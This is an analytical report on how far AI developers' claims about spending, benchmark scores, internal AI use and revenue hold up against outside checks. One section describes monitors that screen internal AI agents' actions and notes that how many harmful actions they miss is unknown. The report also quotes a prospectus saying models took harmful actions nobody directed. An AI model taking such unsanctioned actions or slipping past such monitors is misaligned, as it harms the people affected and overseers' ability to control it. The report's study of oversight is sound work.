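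This judgement is reasonable but uncertain, because a better training method could also have raised the scores. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵, in which case both of Inflection's statements could be right. Inflection didn't build GPT-4, so its 40% figure may also depend on an estimate.

### Estimates tested by later disclosures

Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public allowed a rare test of Epoch AI's estimate of the company's 2025 spending. Epoch AI had based the estimate on reports in The Information, a technology news outlet. The reported training spending was $4.1 billion. The reported gross margin of 40% implied that Anthropic spent the other 60% of its $4.5 billion revenue, or $2.7 billion, on running its models. Together these came to $6.8 billion, and Epoch AI later used a 90% interval of $5.67 billion to $8.16 billion.

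The prospectus gave the true figure as $7.33 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). The estimate was 7% too low, but the true figure was well inside its interval.

The estimate of Anthropic's total expenses was less accurate, at $9.7 billion against $12.65 billion in the prospectus. Epoch AI had calculated it from a projected loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, so part of the gap may come from costs that this measure excludes. Epoch AI had called its Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative" but gave no range for the total.

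Press reports on Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026 were also close, within about 10% for each quarter. In May, Epoch AI cited reports that spending would rise from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the filing gave $8.95 billion for the first half of the year. FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026) puts the second quarter at $5.6 billion, which leaves about $3.35 billion for the first.

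These successes mostly show that the leaked figures were accurate, since the estimates started from numbers that probably came from inside the company. They provide much less support for estimates based on satellite images or benchmark scores. The filing contains no figures for gigawatts or chip mix, as Tom's Hardware notes, so it can't be used to check the estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

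## Developers' benchmark scores against independent tests

Outsiders could check the estimate of Anthropic's spending only because the company filed to sell shares. Benchmark scores are much easier to check, since anyone who can pay for access to a model can run the same test and compare results. But a developer's launch table can mislead even if every score is accurate, because the developer chose which tests to include.

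### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own results. From each of eight developers, it took the best model that it had tested itself, among models released between 2023 and 2025. For each one it calculated

*z* = (developer's score − Epoch AI's score) / Epoch AI's standard error.

A *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in twenty.

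| Model | Developer | Epoch AI | Standard error | Gap | *z* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
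| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

None of the gaps is close to significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. The last row doesn't test a developer's honesty, because Mistral published no GPQA result for this model and Epoch AI instead used an outside tester's score that the company had endorsed.

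The other seven results are weaker evidence than they look. With a standard error of 2.6 points, as for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a gap has to exceed 5.1 points to be statistically significant. Chance can also make a real gap look smaller, so the test would detect a true gap of about 7 points four times in five. It would miss a developer that added 5 points to its score about half the time.

Pooling the seven self-reports gives a more sensitive test. The average gap is +1.1 points. If the errors are independent, its standard error is

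√(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7²)/7 ≈ 1.0 point,

and the 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to +3.1. This is compatible with no overstatement at all, but not with an average overstatement of 5 points.

Even this interval is probably too wide. Most of Epoch AI's standard error comes from which questions happen to be in the test, and that error largely cancels out when both testers use the same questions. The seven gaps vary much less than the standard errors imply, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. An interval based on that variation runs from +0.2 to +2.1. Seven models are too few to be sure, but developers may well overstate their GPQA scores by about one point (two questions).

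The comparison covers one model per developer, on a multiple-choice test where the harness has little effect. Anthropic's model is Claude Opus 4.1, so the table doesn't include the 10-point gap that Epoch AI found for the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### A larger study with a larger gap

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), from SPAR, a research programme on AI safety and governance, reports a much larger gap. Sam Donahue, a SPAR fellow, matched developers' scores with outside scores for the same model on the same test. In 194 such pairs, the developers' scores averaged 5.0 points higher (95% interval 3.51 to 6.55).

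American and Chinese developers didn't differ significantly in accuracy. The site's main page gives a p-value of 0.29 for the comparison, while *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives 0.13. Neither value shows that the two groups are equally accurate.

Matching scores across databases is hard because they use different names for the same model. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, the scores come from Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and LLM Stats, a site that collects developers' claims. An AI model first groups the names of organisations, then groups each organisation's model names and gives every match a confidence score. If the confidence score is below 0.85, the AI model repeats the matching three times, and the match counts only if all three attempts agree. Benchmark names go through the same process.

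Each pair then gets a quality tier. Gold pairs have the same model, the same version of the benchmark and the same test set-up. Silver pairs are uncertain on one of the three, and Bronze pairs have explicitly different set-ups. A gap in a Bronze pair may come entirely from the set-up. For example, a developer's score may be higher because it let its model use a calculator and the outside tester didn't, which doesn't mean the developer exaggerated.

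SPAR lists the project's weaknesses. A single AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, verifies the matches, so it could repeat the same mistake many times. An audit of the method found 27 problems, including a bias towards reasoning models in the choice of model variants. If the process matched a developer's score at full reasoning effort with an independent score at a lower setting, the developer would appear to have overstated its result.

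The methodology page also conflicts with the headline. Its example of a matched pair is the two GPQA Diamond scores for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Xiaomi reported 83.7% and Artificial Analysis reported 83.5%. SPAR calls this 0.2-point gap "typical of the overall mean over-reporting bias", but the reported mean is 25 times as large.

Both figures could be right if "typical" means the most common size of gap and a few gaps are very large. The interval around the mean implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If five-sixths of the pairs had a gap of 0.2 points and the rest averaged 29, the mean would be 5.0 and the standard deviation would be close to 11. SPAR does report a skew towards large positive gaps. If the gaps are distributed this way, "5 points" would describe hardly any actual pair, and it would be more useful to ask what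 went wrong in the extreme ones.

Different tests could therefore explain much of the disagreement between Donahue and Epoch AI. His example from GPQA Diamond fits Epoch AI's results well, but his average covers 15 benchmarks, and the harness can make a much larger difference on tests where models use tools. He also includes many more models than Epoch AI's eight and relies on automated matching, whereas Epoch AI chose its models by hand. Comparing the two studies on GPQA Diamond alone would show how much they still disagree when the test is the same.

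Neither study covers a representative sample of developers' claims. Reuel and colleagues found scores from more than one party for only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs. Developers may be more careful on tests that outsiders are likely to repeat. If so, unchecked scores would be less reliable than the ones in these studies.

LLM Stats' *Benchmaxxed AI Models* reports a correlation of 0.79 between developers' coding claims and outside evidence for 49 models, so the claims put models in roughly the right order. LLM Stats is a commercial tracker, and its outside evidence includes votes from its own users. The correlation doesn't measure how much developers overstate their scores, because it would still be 0.79 if every developer added 5 points to every score.

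### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, when no other model could solve more than about 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch AI tested it and found that it solved about 10%, according to a press report carried by BusinessGhana.

The scores differ partly because OpenAI had released a different model. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was tuned for chat and product use, and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. OpenAI's chief research officer had mentioned "aggressive test-time compute settings" when he announced the 25% score. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses to answer a question, and using more of it usually gives better answers but costs more.

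The test had changed too. OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. The change probably can't explain the whole drop. A model that solves 25% of 180 problems solves 45. If the later set included all the earlier problems and the model failed all 110 new ones, it would still score 45/290, or 15.5%. Epoch AI also suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness.

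OpenAI had also published a lower score in December, which matched Epoch AI's result. The 25% was therefore accurate for one version run with a lot of computing power, but misleading as a description of the product customers later got. A reader in December couldn't have known this, because the product didn't exist yet.

### Repeated attempts and favourable prompts

Letting a model answer several times can raise its score without any change to the model. Suppose it has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If the tester gives credit when any of *k* independent attempts succeeds, the chance of credit is

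1 − (1 − 0.3)^*k*,

which is 76% for four attempts. Majority voting is a less generous method, in which the tester marks only the model's most common answer. If a model chooses between two answers and is right 60% of the time, the majority of five attempts is right 68% of the time. A customer could use this method as well, at five times the cost, so the score is legitimate if the developer says how it got it. Epoch AI found no evidence of majority voting in the GPQA scores that it compared.

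Developers can also raise their scores a little through their choice of prompt. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The researchers ran each model with many plausible prompts and found that most models' reported scores were above the median of their results. If developers had chosen prompts without regard to the scores, only about half of the reported scores would be above the median.

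This can happen without any intention to cheat, when a developer tries several prompts while building a model and then reports the best result. The same practice could produce the one-point gap on GPQA Diamond, although chat models may respond differently to prompts than embedding models do.

### The other Llama 4

LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is a website where visitors give the same prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site calculates ratings from the votes. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, one of them, Maverick, reached second place.

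The model on LMArena differed from the one Meta had released for download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was customised to appeal to voters. According to The Decoder (2025), LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

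LMArena then tested the ordinary version, which ranked below GPT-4o and other models released months earlier. TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a user's post listing it in 32nd place.

In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But Meta didn't explain that the result came from a different model than the one people could download. LMArena later changed its policies.

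Maverick is also in Epoch AI's GPQA table, where Meta's score was 2.8 points higher than Epoch AI's. GPQA is multiple-choice, so tuning a model's style, such as its use of emoticons, has little effect on its score. How accurately a developer reports scores on a test like GPQA is therefore weak evidence about its claims on a test where style can win votes.

Companies could also enter many versions privately before choosing one. Meta tested as many as 27 in one month before releasing Llama 4. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated the effect and found that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

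Some of that gain can be real, since the best of ten different versions may be better than the rest, but luck alone can also produce a gain. If a company enters the same model ten times and each rating has a random error of about 10 points, the highest rating will on average be 15 points too high. The researchers tested this on the real site and found that even identical models could gain from multiple entries.

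LMArena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, which prevents the company from advertising a score for a version it never releases. This policy removes the benefit of a lucky score in earlier testing only if the released model starts again with new votes.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight?

A developer can report every score accurately and still give a false impression through its choice of tests. A clear example is DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that CAISI tested in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI concluded from its own tests that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models, at roughly the level of GPT-5.

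CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond, and on most of the tests in CAISI's table, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, so false scores don't explain the difference.

| Test | Subject | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 92% | 97% | +5 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 94% | 96% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95% | 96% | +1 |
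| FrontierScience | Science | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 46% | 32%, partly imputed | −14 |
| PortBench | Software | 60% | 44% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% | −17 |

V4 Pro is ahead by an average of 0.7 points on the first six tests but behind by an average of 15.7 points on the last three, which DeepSeek's report did not include.

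One possible reason for this pattern is that DeepSeek trained the model on public test questions or similar material. That would help much less on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, and on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set, which few outsiders have had access to. But V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from challenges on an existing cybersecurity platform, so the secrecy of the tests is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The model may be weaker at these tasks, and DeepSeek may have preferred to publish results that showed its strengths.

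CAISI says that it chose its tests in advance, not on the basis of results. This prevents the most obvious kind of bias, but CAISI still had to decide which tests to include and how much each one counted. It gives each of the five subjects equal weight. CAISI's full calculation uses 16 benchmarks, but if the nine in the table were the only ones, the three with the largest gaps would have half the total weight, because they make up all of cybersecurity, all of abstract reasoning and half of software. They would have only a third if each test had equal weight. With different weights, the same scores might produce a lag shorter than eight months.

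Independent measures of the gap between the two countries also differ. Fortune (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found China had nearly closed the gap, based on Arena scores. Donahue puts the gap at between 1.4% and 6.8%, depending on the index he uses.

His lowest figure comes from outside tests alone, and he says it is low because it excludes developers' inflated scores. But he also finds that American and Chinese developers overstate their scores by the same amount, so removing the overstatement shouldn't change the gap between them much. The choice of tests is a more likely cause, as it was for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

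### GLM-5.2 and the missing results

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar pattern for another Chinese model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and described it as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 in ability.

CAISI largely accepted the claim about open models. It also reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test, AIME 2026. On GPQA Diamond and two of CAISI's three mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI's software results gave much less support to the comparison with Claude. On PortBench, which involves rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The standard error of that 19-point gap is about 6 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2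 level with GPT-5.2, a model from six months earlier.

Z.ai published no results for cybersecurity, resistance to hijacking, or safeguards against misuse. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. But CAISI also found that publicly available hijacking attacks never worked on the model, a good result that Z.ai could have advertised. A score may be missing because the developer never ran the test, not necessarily because the result was bad.

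### What developers leave out

Reports on a model's social effects have larger gaps. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports from developers and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. It scored the detail on each of seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a full account. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

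This comparison probably favours the outside studies. The researchers searched for outside studies on each topic, so the ones they found were likely to discuss it in detail. They included developers' reports whether or not the reports covered the topic, and counted each omission as zero. Still, the developers' low average shows how little a reader can learn about these topics from a typical launch report.

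Developers' reporting on environmental impact also fell after the third quarter of 2023. They had published such figures before, so the decline can't be due to a lack of ways to measure them. An employee of a for-profit company, one of ten people interviewed at model developers, said that firms "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another interviewee said that developers often run evaluations only when the results help sell the product, affect business results or satisfy a regulator.

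Independent testing can't fill every gap that developers leave. Outsiders can test a model for bias, but they can't observe the working conditions of the people who label its training data. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned those conditions, and outside studies hardly covered them either.

Technical reports rarely include outside tests. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, found third-party evaluations in only eight of 40 randomly sampled reports on models that anyone can download. The scores given for rival models are another problem. Developers retested all the rivals under one set-up in eight reports, and copied at least some scores from elsewhere in 22.

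When a developer copies a rival's score, the comparison can unfairly favour either side. The developer may have carefully tuned its own result while the rival's score came from a basic harness, or the reverse. Readers can't tell which unless the developer states where each score came from.

Two AI models read and coded the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. A program checked that each quotation the models relied on was in the text, but it couldn't check whether they had interpreted it correctly. The first two models agreed well on the items about outside testing and copied scores, so the basic finding is probably right even if a few reports are in the wrong category.

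### Problems with outside testers

Keeping a test private makes it hard to train on, but also hard to check. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public, and it found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems it audited. Nobody outside CAISI can examine PortBench this way. If its instructions were unclear, or if its checks rejected correct programs, DeepSeek and Z.ai could not show it.

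CAISI plans to publish a detailed description of PortBench, which will help readers assess the method but not find faults in individual tasks. Letting a second organisation inspect the tasks in confidence would be a better safeguard. Until then, the best support for the PortBench result is that V4 Pro did about equally badly on ARC-AGI-2, a private test from a different organisation that is unlikely to have the same faults.

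Weak elicitation is a more serious problem. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a smaller model than o3, solved over 32% of FrontierMath's problems on the first attempt with a Python tool. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that Epoch AI got only 11% with its own harness. Epoch AI said that it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods. The two scores alone don't show whether OpenAI exaggerated or Epoch AI's harness failed to draw out much of the model's ability.

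When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai had published. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. A tester who didn't know about the prompt could have wrongly accused Z.ai of inflating its results.

Outside testers can best check their setup by using the developer's recommended settings and reproducing one of its published scores before running anything else. CAISI did both for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. But the scores it reproduced came from GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, where a model only has to answer questions, so they don't show whether CAISI's harness works well for long tasks with tools, such as those in PortBench. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, harness and limits on computing.

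CAISI gives every model the same harness and budget, so a weak setup would lower all the scores, though it could hurt some models more than others. A poor harness might explain part of V4 Pro's 16-point deficit on PortBench, since harness changes have moved other models' scores by up to 15 points on SWE-bench Verified. It is a less convincing explanation for the deficit on ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI didn't run with its agent harness.

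Some of the money for outside testing comes from the companies being tested. OpenAI commissioned 300 of FrontierMath's problems and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that an AI company was paying for them. OpenAI, unlike its competitors, could also see nearly all the solutions.

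Epoch AI replied by publishing the terms, promising earlier disclosure in future, and withholding the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. It also kept the right to publish results for any model and used it to report an unflattering 10% for o3, which is good evidence that the funding didn't control what it published. The 50 withheld problems are less reassuring, because the standard error is 6 points for a model that solves about 25% of them, so only a very large unfair advantage on the other problems would be visible.

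National interest can bias an evaluation even when no company pays for it. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in showing that American models are ahead, and both of these reports found that Chinese models were behind. However, CAISI also published results that favour DeepSeek, which it could have left out if it wanted only to make Chinese models look bad. V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, and it cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

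A subtler bias may come from which versions of the models are tested. In the main capability tests for its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used versions of the leading American models with some safeguards switched off so that they wouldn't refuse tasks. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but the public can't use those versions, so the American lead in cybersecurity may be smaller among publicly available products.

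If CAISI published its list of tests and their weights before each evaluation, outsiders could confirm that it had kept to its plan. A stronger check would be for a testing body in another country to run the same models on its own tests. If it also found a lag of about eight months, American interests would be an unlikely explanation.

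## Figures that only the laboratory can observe

Outsiders can rerun a benchmark, but nobody outside Anthropic can count how much of the company's code Claude writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly argues that public benchmarks can't show AI's effect on AI research, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

| Indicator | Who defines it | Who measures it | What an outsider can check |
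|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | The company | The company | Almost nothing, if the code is private |
| Share of research led by AI | Epoch AI wrote the scale, and Anthropic applies it | Anthropic's own models | Whether the published definition fits the scale |
| Speed-up of research | The company | The company, partly by asking staff | Release dates and test scores of finished models |
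| Internal incidents | The company | The company's monitoring software | Only incidents that affect someone outside |
| Revenue | Accounting rules, or the company for a "run rate" | The company, with auditors for annual accounts | Published accounts, if there are any |

Revenue is the only one of the five figures with an established system of outside checks. When a laboratory publishes accounts, readers can see how accurate its earlier claims were.

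### How much code AI writes

Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which summarises the company's share prospectus. The two figures may not form a trend, because "merged code" and "contributions" may be different units. For example, if Claude makes nine changes of 10 lines each and an engineer makes one change of 210 lines, Claude has written 90% of the contributions but only 30% of the lines.

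Google has used other definitions. In 2024 its researchers divided the characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of accepted and hand-typed characters, excluding pasted code, and got about 50%. A few months later Google's chief executive said that AI generated more than a quarter of all new code at the company, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Both figures could be right, because "all new code" includes code that nobody typed. Neither is comparable with Anthropic's 80%, which also counts whole programs that Claude wrote without an engineer at the keyboard.

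More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Both can be true if much of the extra code has little value, or if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next.

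### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, according to which Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The index uses the scale that Epoch AI proposed for its list of research tasks. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels, which run from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

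A person therefore still supervises the 26%, and Anthropic says that none of the work it measured has reached AL5. More than 90% is at AL3 or above, so at least 64% is at AL3. Much of the index depends on the boundary between AL3 and AL4, and two careful raters could easily disagree about whether a researcher's direction was "close".

Anthropic's own models did the rating, from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work, and the lack of a standard method. Suppose that Claude really led 20% of the work. If the rater recognised 90% of those cases but also wrongly gave "leads" to 10% of the other work, the index would be

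0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%.

The February figure rules out a constant error of this size. A rater that made this mistake 10% of the time would have reported about 10% in February even if Claude had led none of the work. But the error rate could have changed by August, for example if a newer version of Claude rated the August work, or if AI agents had begun to write more of the records and overstated their own role. The rise is probably real, but its size is much less certain.

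Even a perfectly rated 26% would not tell readers how much faster research has become. Let *w* be the share of the work at each level, in the hours that people would need for it, and *s* the factor by which AI speeds up that level. The overall speed-up is 1 divided by the sum of *w*/*s*. If the 26% took no time at all and nothing else changed, research would be only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. If Claude instead made the AL4 work 10 times faster and the AL3 work 1.5 times faster, the result would be

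1/(0.26/10 + 0.64/1.5 + 0.10) ≈ 1.8.

The speed-ups in this example are invented, but they show that a 26% index is consistent with Anthropic's view that its research was not yet twice as fast.

METR's later best guess of a doubling in a year doesn't contradict that view either, because the two comparisons have different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with the same research without AI. A comparison with the previous year also includes the effect of extra chips and staff, and Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September.

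### When developers misjudge their own speed

Companies often estimate speed-ups from AI by asking their staff, which can give the wrong answer even when everyone is honest. METR showed this in a randomised trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. The two groups of tasks should therefore have been about equally hard.

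The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 39% longer.

The sample was small, and the developers' deep knowledge of their projects left less for AI to add. The trial also used tools from early 2025, and METR's follow-up suggests that the slowdown didn't last. In February 2026 METR reported that developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for newly recruited developers was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

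Both intervals include zero effect, and METR thought the estimates were unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing, and METR decided to change the design. The follow-up is a good reason to stop quoting "19% slower" as a fact about current tools. It doesn't change the first trial's other result, that skilled people misjudged the effect of AI on their own work by 39 percentage points.

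The same problem affects Anthropic's evidence. Its February 2026 Risk Report relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions, and METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, but not that research was faster or slower than Anthropic had said.

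### Counting incidents

About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A monitoring system checked more than 1 billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total.

The number of blocked actions can differ from the number of harmful actions agents attempted. If every block was correct and the monitor caught 90% of harmful actions, agents attempted about 24,000. If it caught only 10%, they attempted over 200,000. The published rate would be the same in both cases. It could also fall without any improvement in behaviour if agents took more routine actions.

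A separate system reviews records of the agents' work afterwards. Mint reports that this system flags roughly 100,000 records a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. The number that reach a reviewer may depend more on how many cases Anthropic's reviewers have time to read than on how many are serious. To estimate what both systems miss, someone would have to plant harmful actions or have people read a random sample of the records that neither system flagged.

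Anthropic also reported that, in a sample week from 13 to 20 July, about 6% of its computing for AI research went to safety work. The company decides what counts as safety work and which week to publish. It calls the figure conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on people than on computing. An evaluator with access to the records could at least check whether other weeks looked similar.

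### Revenue: from run rate to accounts

AI companies often announce a run rate, which converts recent sales into a yearly figure. Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters Breakingviews report from May in which an unnamed source explained Anthropic's formula:

run rate = 13 × usage fees from the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees.

*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the prospectus later confirmed the figure. The recent sales are measured, but the yearly total is extrapolated from them on the assumption that the next 12 months will look like the last four weeks.

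Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. It reports revenue of $4.585 billion for 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). The company had put its run rate at about $9 billion at the end of that year, so anyone who mistook the run rate for the year's revenue overestimated it by a factor of almost two.

The claim itself is well supported. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives revenue of $2.545 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves $2.04 billion of the year's revenue for the last quarter, an annual rate of $8.2 billion. Revenue was up 48% from the previous quarter. At that pace, the annual rate in mid-December would have been about $9.3 billion.

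The table compares this and later claims with four times the revenue of the relevant quarter. Willison collected the first three from Anthropic's announcements, and Ehsan calculated the last from the prospectus.

| Date of run rate | Run rate | Quarter's revenue × 4 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | $8.2 billion |
| Early April 2026 | Over $30 billion | $18.9 billion (January to March) |
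| May 2026 | Over $47 billion | $46.2 billion (April to June) |
| End of September 2026 | About $71 billion | $67.8 billion (July to September) |

April has the largest gap, but revenue was rising so fast that the next quarter's rate was more than double. None of the four claims looks clearly inflated.

The numbers in a prospectus carry different levels of assurance. US rules require audits of the annual accounts but not of the later quarters, and the filing says that nobody has independently verified the run rate. The "90% of contributions" isn't an accounting figure. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can ask a company to substantiate its business claims. But the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy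 of this prospectus". The main safeguard for unaudited figures is that investors can sue over false ones.

OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus. It announced in June that it had filed paperwork with the SEC (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*), but has since delayed its listing until 2027. Most of its figures therefore come from executives or unnamed sources, and the figures don't all agree. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer later said annualised revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of that month.

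Another leak supports the lower number. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, up nearly 50% from the second quarter, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Four quarters at that level would total $40 billion. If revenue grew steadily at 50% a quarter, the annualized rate would reach about $49 billion by the end of September. The $70 billion may have included something the chief financial officer left out, such as signed contracts, but this can't be checked without a definition.

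The same source said that revenue had nearly tripled in a year, which implies a little over $3.3 billion for the third quarter of 2025. This fits OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that the accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion, an average of $3.27 billion a quarter, and that the Financial Times verified the accounts. An unnamed source can thus be accurate or badly wrong, and a reader can often find out only by checking the number against others.

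Even audited totals from two companies may not be comparable. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the provider's share as a cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If the customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 in revenue, while a company that counted only what it received would record $80.

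### Admissions that cost the company something

Some self-reports make the company look worse. Anthropic's prospectus says its models have taken "harmful actions that no user or third party directed". It also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, as Mint reports. A company gains little by making up such claims, so they deserve more weight than claims that help sell its product.

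But these admissions don't deserve full weight, because they can also serve the company. Investors who lose money can sue over a risk that a prospectus left out, so lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of. Anthropic's prospectus lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages. A statement that something has already happened is much stronger evidence than a warning that it may. The estimate of 5% to 7% is also Anthropic's own, and it can include only the violations Anthropic detected.

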